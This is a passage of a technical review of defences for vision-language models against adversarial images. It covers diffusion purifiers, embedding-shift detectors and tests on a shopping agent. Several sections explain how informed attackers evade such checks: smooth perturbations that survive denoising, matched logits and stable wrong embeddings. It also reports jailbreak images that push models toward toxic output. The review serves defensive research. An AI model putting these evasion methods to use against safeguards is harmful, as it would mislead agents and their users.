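CIDER decides whether to refuse an image by measuring how its embedding moves. A purifier can use a similar measurement to decide how much noise to add before denoising. DiffPure adds the same amount to every image, which may be too little for a strong perturbation and destroys more detail than necessary when the perturbation is faint. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes DiffCAP, a purifier that adds noise gradually, checks the embedding after every step, and starts denoising once the embedding changes little between steps.

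### When DiffCAP stops adding noise

DiffCAP uses DiffPure's noising formula and its time scale from 0 to 1, but moves the time $t$ forward in steps of 0.01. After each step, it embeds the noisy picture with CLIP and compares the result with the embedding from the step before. It stops when

$$\cos\left(E(x_t),\, E(x_{t+0.01})\right) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is 0.96 by default. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and the VLM receives the cleaned picture.

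In a hypothetical example, an image's embedding after DiffCAP's first noise step has a similarity of 0.88 to the original embedding. The second step's embedding has a similarity of 0.93 to the first's, and the third's has a similarity of 0.97 to the second's, which is high enough for DiffCAP to stop. A detector that looks for embedding shifts would treat the early changes as a sign of a possible attack, but DiffCAP responds to them by adding more noise. It doesn't flag images, and it compares two noisy versions of an image with each other, not the image before and after denoising.

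To set $\tau$, Fu and colleagues took 100 clean pictures and their adversarial versions and added noise to both in the same small steps. At each step, they measured how similar each picture's embedding was to its embedding at the previous step. They stopped when the similarities for clean and adversarial pictures became statistically indistinguishable, and used the clean pictures' average similarity at that step as the threshold. Repeating this with up to 300 pairs gave almost the same value, 0.958 ± 0.003. The threshold was 0.95 for ImageNet photographs and 0.97 for sketches and handwritten digits. Setting it requires examples of the attack, as it does for MirrorCheck.

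Two theorems support the rule. One borrows a result about classifiers under Gaussian noise. Suppose a classifier gives noisy copies of the clean picture the right label with probability at least $p_1$, and any other label with probability at most $p_2$. The right label is then also the most likely one for noisy copies of the attacked picture, provided that

$$\sigma > \frac{2\,\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

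where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise relative to the picture, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

This requires a lot of noise. If the attacker has changed every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 2/255, and $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.1, then $\sigma$ has to exceed 4.7 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. That is more than twice the brightness range, and no classifier could recognise anything in such a picture. At a $t$ of 0.075, the level that Fu and colleagues take from DiffPure, $\sigma$ is only about 0.26, and DiffCAP usually stops earlier than that. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the amounts of noise DiffCAP uses.

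The other theorem gives an upper limit on how far the embedding moves per step, and this limit shrinks as noise builds up. This is true for both clean and attacked images, so a stable embedding doesn't prove that the perturbation is gone.

The rule may also stop too early. For budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues made DiffCAP continue to a $t$ of at least 0.04, whatever the embedding did, but a real defender doesn't know the budget in advance. DiffCAP could also stop almost at once if an adversarial embedding hardly moves under weak noise, which is the "false stability" that Xing and colleagues found in CLIP.

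### Published results

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP on 500 pictures per dataset, against oblivious attackers. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The caption score measures how well the model's captions match human ones, and the other columns give accuracy on questions about pictures:

| Defence | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | General questions, clean | General questions, attacked | Text in pictures, clean | Text in pictures, attacked |
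|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Trainable JPEG filter | 113.3 | 77.2 | 68.8% | 45.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| CLIPure | 115.1 | 3.4 | 73.3% | 2.1% | 36.1% | 1.4% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 67.3% | 66.0% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 70.3% | 68.5% | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffCAP did best on attacked pictures in all three tasks and took 1.1 seconds per picture, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. But diffusion models can easily lose small letters when they redraw a picture. On TextVQA, where questions require reading words in a photograph, DiffCAP lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by 8.8 percentage points, nearly a quarter of the original figure. DiffPure lowered it by almost twice as much.

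Fu and Zhang distinguish defences that clean the picture from those that clean its embedding. CLIPure is of the second kind, and it cleans only the single embedding that summarises the whole picture. That is enough for classification with CLIP, where it kept 84.6% accuracy on one dataset, compared with 81.1% for DiffCAP. It fails with VLMs because a VLM writes its answer from many other embeddings that describe parts of the picture, and CLIPure leaves the attacker's changes to those in place.

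In a small test of jailbreak images on MiniGPT-4, 24 of 40 harmful prompts succeeded with the attacked picture, 14 after DiffCAP processed it, and 16 with a clean picture. The attack had therefore added only eight successes over the clean picture for DiffCAP to remove.

Fu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with a budget of 8/255 on 100 pictures per dataset. LLaVA's caption score with DiffCAP fell only from 122.2 to 114.9. However, the attack used BPDA, and DiffPure had looked about twice as robust under BPDA as under attacks that used exact gradients. The result is therefore weak evidence that DiffCAP resists an attacker who knows about the defense.

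### DiffPure-VLM: training the model to tolerate leftover noise

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffPure-VLM, a defence that purifies the picture lightly and fine-tunes the VLM to cope with the noise that remains. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked eight purifiers.)

They started from the finding that plain random noise makes VLMs less safe. On 1,200 text prompts chosen to draw out toxic language, MiniGPT-4 gave toxic responses to 34.8% when the accompanying picture was clean. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30/255 to the picture raised the share to 44.1%. Adversarial pictures raised it to between 53.6% and 67.2%, depending on the perturbation budget. After light purification, those same pictures gave about 45% at every budget, close to the rate for random noise.

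This suggests that light purification turns a perturbation into something like random noise. Wang and colleagues found further support in the pixel differences between purified and clean pictures, which roughly followed a bell curve. In the embeddings from MiniGPT-4's image encoder, the purified pictures were also closer than the attacked ones to clean pictures with random noise added.

They then fine-tuned three VLMs on about 6,500 examples, 2,000 of them about safety, and added random noise to 70% of the training pictures. The table shows the share of toxic responses, with an attack budget of 32/255:

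| VLM | Original VLM, clean picture | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked | Fine-tuned, attacked and purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 50.5% | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.7% | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Fine-tuning made the models safer with clean pictures but left them vulnerable to optimised perturbations. Adding purification brought the rate back to roughly its level for clean pictures, which was still 44% for LLaVA. At a budget of 64/255, the same light purification left InternVL2 at 40.9% and MiniGPT-4 at 30.3%. Doubling the number of diffusion steps lowered these rates to 35.7% and 10.6%, so the right amount of noise again depended on the strength of the attack.

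The attackers had optimised their pictures without the purifier, so these results apply only to attackers who are unaware of it. DiffPure-VLM also shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model accepts, and then enlarges it again. Wang and colleagues warned that the resizing could distort the picture.

### An agent that shops and reads

Shrinking images does more harm when an agent has to read small print. Lin, Guo and colleagues measured this harm in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), using an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM.

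In one task, the agent sees a shop page of 960 by 540 pixels with five products, each with a photograph, number, price and rating. It has to choose the product named in the search box. The attacker perturbs the photograph of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The perturbation can be up to 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, so it is visible, but two people identified the objects in perturbed photographs at least as accurately as in clean ones. In the other task, the agent answers TextVQA questions, and the attacker may change the whole photograph by up to 8/255.

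Besides DiffCAP, Lin and colleagues tested two purifiers that adapt the noise to the picture. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds more noise to the areas that a classifier attends to most, which it locates from the activity in the classifier's layers. The noise level $t$ is 0.4 in those areas and 0.2 elsewhere. The diffusion model denoises the noisier areas first. At each step, it cleans them a little, and the purifier fills in the rest of the picture with a freshly noised copy of the input. Once the noise level has fallen to 0.2 everywhere, the model denoises the whole picture together.

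Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, introduced SSNI, which estimates one noise level per picture. It uses a network that computes how steeply the probability of a picture rises towards more ordinary pictures. A steep slope suggests an unusual picture. With $n(x)$ for the length of this slope, averaged over several light noise levels, SSNI sets

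$$t(x) = \frac{t^* + b}{1 + e^{-(n(x) - \mu)/\kappa}}$$

where $t^*$ is DiffPure's fixed level, $\mu$ is the average of $n$ over clean pictures, $b$ raises the maximum, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the level responds. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that $n$ rose steadily as the attack's budget grew from 0 to 8/255. SSNI raised DiffPure's clean accuracy there from 89.7% to 93.3%, but its robust accuracy hardly changed, from 48.0% to 48.6%.

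Lin and colleagues first checked their versions of the purifiers. Their DiffCAP scored 83.1% on clean pictures from Caltech101 and 80.5% on attacked ones, close to the published 82.6% and 80.9%. For the agent, they split each input into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, purified the tiles and blended them back together, so the picture kept its native resolution. They also reduced Divide-and-Conquer from 200 denoising steps to four, which cut the time for a shop page from 46 seconds to about one second without a clear loss of robustness.

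### The cost of reading through a purifier

On 250 TextVQA questions, four-step Divide-and-Conquer lowered accuracy by 35.7 points when the purifier shrank the photograph first (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0) and by 4.0 points at native resolution (0.5 to 7.6). On 1,000 new questions, the drops were 41.5 points with shrinking and 5.9 points at native resolution.

Part of the difference comes from repeated runs. The purifier is random, so the agent may read a word correctly after one run and wrongly after the next. The 4.0-point loss is for a majority vote over 20 runs, and the 35.7-point loss is for a vote over eight. When Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of only four native-resolution runs, the loss was 10.8 points, still far less than the loss from shrinking. Each run takes 1.4 seconds, so 20 in a row take about 28 seconds per photograph.

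Keeping the native resolution doesn't always prevent a large drop in score, either. On an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shrinking the image lowered the score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than the native version did, so the native version must still have lowered it by about 26.5 points.

SSNI and DiffCAP reduced performance less with Qwen3-VL. At native resolution, the drop was 2.8 points (0.4 to 5.5) with SSNI and not measurable with DiffCAP, at −0.8 (−3.1 to 1.5). Results on the shop pages suggest that this is because the two purifiers disturb clean inputs less, and that they also leave more of an attack in place.

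### Robustness on the shop pages

The oblivious attacker had eight perturbations for each page. Five were smooth, with brightness changing gradually across the photograph. The other three could survive the compression, resizing, noise and blur that pictures often go through on the web. A page counted as a success only if the defence withstood all eight. Without a defence, at least one perturbation made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages, so the agent's accuracy was at most 28%.

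The adaptive attacker computed a new perturbation for each page with the defence in place. The brackets give 95% intervals:

| Defence | Clean cost, 200 pages | Accuracy, oblivious attacker, 60 pages | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0), 60 pages |
| Same, more noise outside the attended areas | 5.3 points | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0), 60 pages |
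| One fixed noise level, 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3), 60 pages |
| SSNI | 2.5 points | 56.7% (43.3–68.3) | 30.0% (10.0–50.0), 20 pages |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7), 60 pages |
| Bit-depth reduction, 3 bits | 3.0 points | 36.7% (25.0–48.3) | not tested |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 point | 30.0% (18.3–41.7) | 10.0% (0.0–25.0), 20 pages |

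Against the oblivious attacker, DiffCAP was hardly better than no defence. Divide-and-Conquer kept more than twice the accuracy of JPEG, with the same loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The ranking was similar on 273 new pages, where Divide-and-Conquer kept 83.2%, JPEG 44.0% and DiffCAP 39.2%.

Stronger settings of the simple filters didn't close the gap. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% but lowered performance on clean pages by 7.5 points. Bit-depth reduction, which feature squeezing also used for detection, was no more robust with two bits than with three, and its loss on clean pages rose to 10 points.

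JPEG's protection also depends on which compression settings the attacker has prepared for. On 126 TextVQA photographs with faint perturbations, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against attacks optimised to survive qualities from 60 to 95. When Lin and colleagues added an attack optimised for qualities down to 10, accuracy dropped to 57.1%. That attacker has only prepared for heavier compression and still doesn't know which defence is in use.

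### Why the adaptive figures are upper bounds

A successful attack proves that the defence fails on that page, but an attack may fail only because the search was too short or followed poor gradients. As long as the tester keeps the best perturbation found for each page, a better attack can only lower the measured accuracy. The 57.5% is therefore an upper bound on Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy under attack on these pages, apart from sampling error.

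Lin and colleagues used exact gradients through the diffusion model, a much stronger method than Fu and colleagues had used on DiffCAP. They ran 60 attack steps and averaged over two random draws of the noise at each step. As a check, they continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell 15.0 points (2.5 to 30.0), from 95.0% to 80.0%, so 60 steps had not been enough. Accuracy with Divide-and-Conquer fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%.

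Those starting values are far higher than the ones in the table, which reports the worst result over several kinds of perturbation, including smooth ones. The check therefore probably covered only a perturbation that could vary freely from pixel to pixel. If so, the table's lower values are mostly due to smooth perturbations, and nobody has checked whether a longer search would make smooth ones stronger.

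Another check suggested that the attack's search was imperfect. On ten pages, Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy rose from 70% to 75% as the budget grew from 8/255 to 24/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack would never do worse with it. The sample is tiny, but accuracy fell to 30% at 128/255, which shows that the attack could succeed with a large enough budget.

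Researchers have also designed attacks on VLMs to survive diffusion purification, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which purifier a system uses.

### Estimating the noise level from the picture

SSNI, DiffCAP and Divide-and-Conquer are all designed to infer something about the perturbation from the image itself. On the shop pages, this gave no clear advantage over using one fixed noise level for every image.

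The evidence is strongest for SSNI. Lin and colleagues compared it with a fixed level of 0.175, which gave the same clean accuracy, 90.5%. Against the oblivious attacker, the fixed level kept 75.0% accuracy, 18.3 points more than SSNI (8.3 to 30.0). Its advantage on the fresh pages was 17.9 points (12.8 to 23.4).

They also measured SSNI's estimates directly. On tiles covering the product photograph, the estimate averaged 0.0785 for clean pages. A smooth perturbation raised it by only 0.0008, about 1%, even though the attacker could change each value by up to a quarter of the brightness range. This is probably because gradual changes in brightness or colour look like shadows or patterned surfaces, which are common in ordinary photographs. Sun and colleagues had seen the estimate rise with the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, but their perturbations were faint and came from ordinary PGD.

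SSNI's estimates were somewhat useful. Its noise level averaged 0.048 over the attacked pages, and it kept 56.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for a fixed level of 0.048. SSNI seems to have added more noise to photographs than to plainer parts of the page, which helped, but it didn't add enough where the attack was.

The smooth perturbations also depend on the attacker controlling the final pixels. Without a defence, they misled the agent on 41 of 60 pages, but on only two after a simulated website shrank the photographs to half size, compressed them and enlarged them again. Perturbations built to survive such processing still misled it on 31 pages. Against those processed pictures, SSNI kept 88.3% accuracy (80.0 to 95.0), close to Divide-and-Conquer's 90.8% (83.3 to 97.5), while DiffCAP kept 60.0%.

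DiffCAP performed poorly, but the cause is unclear. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of its stopping rule, with different thresholds and with embeddings from CLIP or the agent's own image encoder, and accuracy stayed between 28.3% and 35.0%. They did not report where the rule stopped on clean and attacked pages, so we can't tell from their results whether smooth perturbations mislead it as they do SSNI.

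Their other results suggest that DiffCAP stopped too soon. They kept Fu and colleagues' minimum level of 0.04, and DiffCAP's accuracy of 30.0% fell between the 27.1% and 33.3% from fixed levels of 0.025 and 0.048. A fixed level of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point, the same as DiffCAP, but kept 51.7% accuracy under attack (38.3 to 65.0). The visibility of the perturbations doesn't fully explain DiffCAP's weak results, because on TextVQA, with a budget of only 8/255, it kept 60.6% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for SSNI and 87.6% for Divide-and-Conquer.

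Divide-and-Conquer did well on the shop pages, but its estimate of where to add noise made little difference. Without the estimate, accuracy was 84.2% instead of 87.5%, a difference of 3.3 points (−1.7 to 9.2). On the fresh pages, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0).

Smooth perturbations could also get past a detector that compares embeddings before and after denoising, if the denoiser preserves them as part of the scene. Even four-step Divide-and-Conquer, a fairly strong denoiser, typically left about 91% of the smooth perturbations' energy (the sum of their squared changes) in the product photograph, yet the agent usually chose the right product. Lin and colleagues did not measure how far the embeddings moved.

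## What the methods share and what an informed attacker must solve

An attacker who knows about a detector can search on purpose for perturbations that survive denoising, as the smooth ones on the shop pages did. How hard that search is depends on what the system compares, and the main systems differ a good deal:

| System | What it compares | Where | Denoiser or generator | Threshold | Strongest attacker tested |
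|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive filter (2017) | Image before and after | Labels | Quantisation and smoothing | None: any change of label | Knows the filter |
| Feature squeezing | Image before and after | Label probabilities | Bit-depth reduction, median filter, non-local means | Set on clean images | Full access |
| MagNet | Image before and after | Pixels and label probabilities | Autoencoder | Set on clean images | Full access (reformer only); design without weights (whole system) |
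| Guided denoiser | Nothing | | U-net | None | Full access |
| DiffPure | Nothing | | Diffusion model | None | Full access |
| ContraNet | Image and a picture drawn from its label | Learned similarity | Image generator | Cutoff on similarity | Lacks only the discriminators |
| MirrorCheck | Image and a picture drawn from its caption | Image embeddings | Text-to-image model | Set on clean and adversarial images | Full access |
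| CIDER | Image and request, before and after | Image and text embeddings | Diffusion model | Set on clean images with harmful requests | Oblivious |
| DiffPure-VLM | Nothing | | Diffusion model | None | Oblivious |
| DiffCAP | Successive noisy versions | Image embeddings | Diffusion model | Set on clean and adversarial images | Full access |
| Response profiles (2026) | Image, slightly altered copies and 70 text prompts | Image and text embeddings | Mild blur, shifts and contrast changes | Set on clean and adversarial images | Knows the detector |

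"Full access" does not include the random numbers that some systems draw for each image. DiffCAP uses its threshold to decide when to stop adding noise, not whether to raise an alarm.

### What the differences mean for an attacker

Most of these detectors compare an image with a processed copy of itself, so an adversarial image passes if processing changes it little, whatever it shows. ContraNet and MirrorCheck are stricter because they compare the image with one generated from the model's answer. If the VLM labels a perturbed photo of a dog as a bus, the attack passes only if the detector's encoders also embed the photo close to an image of a bus. CIDER is less strict in one respect, because it ignores any movement of the image embedding perpendicular to the request's embedding.

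An attacker faces a different task when the defense cleans images than when it flags them. To defeat a purifier, the attacker needs the cleaned image to fool the model, whether or not the original does. To evade a detector that passes unflagged originals to the model, the attacker needs the original to fool the model and its embedding to stay close to that of the cleaned copy. These tasks overlap, so an attack that fools the model both before and after cleaning may need little change to evade a detector that uses the same denoiser.

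An attacker with a copy of a fixed filter can test an image privately and send it only if it passes. With MirrorCheck's random encoders or DiffPure's noise, the result can change from one run to the next, so the attacker can only estimate the probability that the image will pass.

### The attacker's problem

In general form, an attacker who knows about a detector has to solve

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad s(x + \delta) \le \tau$$

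Here $L$ is low when the model gives the output the attacker wants, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ is its threshold. Without the last condition, this is an ordinary attack. For a purifier, the loss applies to the cleaned image $D(x + \delta)$ and there is no $\tau$. If the detector uses randomness, the score has to stay below the threshold for most random draws.

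The detector adds a condition that the attacker must meet, but it doesn't change the model. Every image that fooled the model without the detector still fools it, so the detector protects the model only if it catches all of those images within the perturbation budget. The defender can't make the threshold $\tau$ arbitrarily strict, because clean images also have to pass. The attacker can adjust 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color image, and the condition restricts only a single number computed from them.

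### Why a stable wrong embedding passes

The shift test measures whether denoising changes an image's embedding, not whether the embedding is correct. A clean photograph of a cat has a stable cat embedding. If an attacker can give a photograph of a dog a similarly stable cat embedding, the test will not detect the attack.

In the invented example from the start, the attacked dog image had the embedding (0.28, 0.96), which denoising changed to (0.60, 0.80), a shift of 0.064. Suppose an informed attacker finds a perturbation with the same starting embedding that denoising changes only to (0.31, 0.95). The shift is about 0.0005, far below the threshold of 0.02, and the model still classifies the image as a cat.

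Researchers have known for years that images can imitate each other in this way. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that perturbs a picture $x$ until a network's inner layer $l$ responds to it much as it responds to a chosen picture $x_t$ of something else:

$$\min_{x'} \; \| f_l(x') - f_l(x_t) \| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

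When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from these inner responses, the results resembled $x_t$, not $x$. Denoising might still destroy this imitation of $x_t$, so an attacker must make it survive denoising to defeat a shift detector.

Evading the detector sometimes weakens the attack. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies attacks that corrupt the future video frames a model predicts before it acts. The detector measures how strongly the model's own denoiser would still change the predicted frames. Against attackers unaware of the detector, its AUROC was 0.89 at the smallest attack budget and 1.00 at the two larger ones. When the attacker also minimised the detector's score, the AUROC fell below 0.5, but the attack no longer corrupted the frames much.

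Here, achieving the attacker's goal came close to triggering the detector, because corrupted frames are unnatural by the denoiser's standard. An attacker who wants a dog classified as a cat does not face this conflict between succeeding and evading detection, because cat embeddings are natural. The attack tested here also optimised a weighted sum of the two goals, which can be hard to do well, so a better attack might achieve both.

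### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Six did much worse than expected even against an attacker unaware of the detector, partly because their designers had tried only weak attacks. One of the six caught 99% of images from simple attacks, but against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

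All ten methods failed against an attacker with full access. Five didn't force the attacker to make larger changes to the image, three forced slightly larger changes, and two forced meaningfully larger changes only on simple datasets.

One of the ten defences blurred the picture by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. When an oblivious attacker changed digits only just enough to cross the category boundary, blurring undid 80% of the attacks. Against an informed attacker, it was as useless as median smoothing, and the attack needed no larger changes than it did without the blur.

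Another detector, by Feinman and colleagues, ran each picture through the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called dropout, and flagged pictures whose predictions varied. It caught 95% of an oblivious attacker's images on CIFAR-10 and 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. The detector looked fairly strong until they traced the attack's problem to their loss function and replaced it, after which the new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

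Another detector from Feinman and colleagues measured how typical an image's embedding was of its category. It rated 80% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images as more typical than the originals. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property separates adversarial images from natural ones in general.

By 2020, designers nearly always tested their own defences against informed attackers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers' own. Two of the thirteen closely resemble the shift test.

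*The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, compares a classifier's logits before and after adding random noise. For the predicted label $y$ and any other label $i$, it computes

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[ z_i(x + \eta) - z_y(x + \eta) \right] + \left[ z_y(x) - z_i(x) \right]$$

where $z$ stands for the logits and $\eta$ for the noise. It flags the image if this is too large for any $i$. If a clean image's label leads by 10 both with and without noise, the terms cancel and the score is 0. PGD tends to produce an excessive lead, say 30, and if noise cuts it to 12, the score is 18. A Carlini–Wagner image has a small lead, but noise easily reverses it, which also raises the score.

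Roth and colleagues reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also tried PGD averaged over the noise, but it still produced an excessive lead. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image's logits match those of a real photograph from another category. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to keep false alarms down. When Tramèr and colleagues also matched the logits under noise, detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate, so the detector flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones.

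The other related method, by Hu and colleagues, tried to close this gap by requiring an image to meet two conditions. Its predicted category must stay the same when noise is added, and an attack must be able to change that category easily. Many adversarial images can meet both conditions, although Hu and colleagues assumed that none could. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet with no image detected. Hu and colleagues had tested their method with an informed attack that combined four loss terms, which probably interfered with each other.

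One defence, which used adversarially trained detectors, did not collapse completely. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best attack lowered its robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues also note that matching another image's logits is hard in an adversarially trained classifier. A shift detector might therefore be harder to evade on such a model, but Malik and colleagues found that hardening CLIP also removes most of the shift the detector relies on.

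### Turning a detector into a classifier

These results concern particular defences, so a new detector might be an exception. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason to doubt that one would be.

A detector, meaning a classifier that can also reject images, is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $d$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within $d$ of $x$. Tramèr proved that such a detector can be used to build a classifier that cannot reject images and is robust on the same clean images at distance $d/2$.

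The new classifier receives a possibly attacked image $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns the detector's label. If not, it searches all images within $d/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose $\hat{x}$ is within $d/2$ of the clean image $x$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. It may find some other image $x'$ first, but

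$$\|x - x'\| \le \|x - \hat{x}\| + \|\hat{x} - x'\| \le \frac{d}{2} + \frac{d}{2} = d$$

The detector is robust at distance $d$, so if it accepts $x'$, it must give $x'$ the correct label. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $d/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $d$ if it rejects every image that has a differently labelled image within $d/2$. Suppose this detector accepted an attacked image with the wrong label. The point halfway between that image and the clean one would then also have the wrong label. This is impossible because that point is within $d/2$ of the clean image, where the classifier is always right. However, the detector's accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

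The theorem allows claims about detection to be compared with better-tested claims about classification. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known classifier at the time, trained without extra data, had about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art, though none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose ImageNet results implied a classifier with at least 67% robust accuracy, when the best available had 54%.

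Passing this check is only weak evidence that a detector works. The results for *The Odds are Odd* implied a plausible robust accuracy of only 66%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

The theorem doesn't rule out detection, and it even allows a detector to handle perturbations twice as large as a classifier can. The classifier it constructs is impractical, since searching every image within $d/2$ of the input is far too slow. Tramèr argues that such a robust classifier would still be a surprising advance, even with unlimited computing time, because robust classification seems to be limited by a shortage of data rather than computation, and the construction needs no extra data.

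For a practical detector, the larger limitation is that the theorem assumes robustness to *every* perturbation within the distance. It doesn't cover the much weaker claim that a detector stops oblivious attackers. The theorem also requires a correct label and a proper distance between images, and the size of an adversarial patch isn't such a distance. A VLM's free-text answers have no single correct label, so the result doesn't carry over directly to MirrorCheck or CIDER. MirrorCheck's accuracy of over 98% against informed attackers at 8/255 still deserves the same suspicion.

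### The case for using a detector anyway

Few real attackers have everything the attackers in these tests have. Many VLMs are available only through an online service, so the attacker has to compute the perturbation on another model and hope it transfers. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

Hiding only the detector helps less. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on different data, attacked the copy, and fooled the original 98% of the time with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Wang and colleagues' attack on a simplified purifier succeeded against eight other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, although the attacker had access to the classifier behind them. They left detectors out of their study because they expect a detector to act as an extra two-way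 classifier, without the weaknesses that purifiers share. If they are right, a secret detector could be harder to evade than a secret purifier.

An attacker without a copy of the system can probe the real one, but the detector may flag any probe. If it flags half of them and the service blocks an account after ten flags, the attacker gets about 20 probes per account. An attacker who plants an image on a web page for other people's agents may get no feedback.

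Random processing makes attacks even harder. Evading the dropout detector on CIFAR-10 required changes about five times larger, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors they tested that was not completely broken, and considered randomness the most promising direction for further work. But an image that fails once may pass on a later try, so a random detector needs a limit on repeated attempts.

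A detector can also be one layer among several. An agent might ask its user to confirm a purchase after an alarm, so a false alarm would delay the user by only a few seconds. Two detectors that each catch 80% of attacks would together catch 96% if their misses were unrelated, but that figure can overestimate the protection against an informed attacker, who looks for images that both detectors miss. Warren He and colleagues found that combining the filters in feature squeezing gave little extra protection against such an attacker.

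The alternatives to detection also have serious limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. Defences with mathematical guarantees usually cover only very small perturbations, and people can still fail to notice larger ones. The operator of a large VLM may therefore have no realistic defence other than an imperfect detector.

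### A detector that learns from several signals

The most recent detector in the table, from October 2026, uses the shift as one measurement among many. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compare an image with 70 general text prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food, using a CLIP-style model that they leave unchanged. They also make slightly shifted, blurred or recoloured copies of the image and average the cosine similarity between its embedding and theirs:

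$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \cos\left(E(x), E(a(x))\right)$$

where $A$ is the set of alterations. This is the shift score with the sign reversed and several weak filters in place of one denoiser. A small neural network combines it with 42 other measurements, most of them about how the image matches the prompts. Since the network learns from examples, it could in principle treat unusual stability as suspicious too, which a fixed threshold on the shift can't do.

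On CIFAR-10 with PGD images, a detector that used only the category measurements caught 74.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding measurements of how stable the embedding and the prompt similarities are when the image is altered raised this to 88.3%, and the full detector reached 92.9%. The full detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a detector that looks only at the classifier's confidence.

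The detector's AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 across three datasets, three models and five attacks when the attackers ignored it. When the network was trained only on PGD images and tested on the other four attacks, the AUROC stayed above 0.90, so detection isn't limited to the attack used in training.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran three attacks that took the detector into account. The detector's average AUROC was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, another set of small photographs, compared with about 0.99 on both when the same attacks did not account for it. Four detectors that measure how unusual an embedding is did worse, at 0.65 to 0.75.

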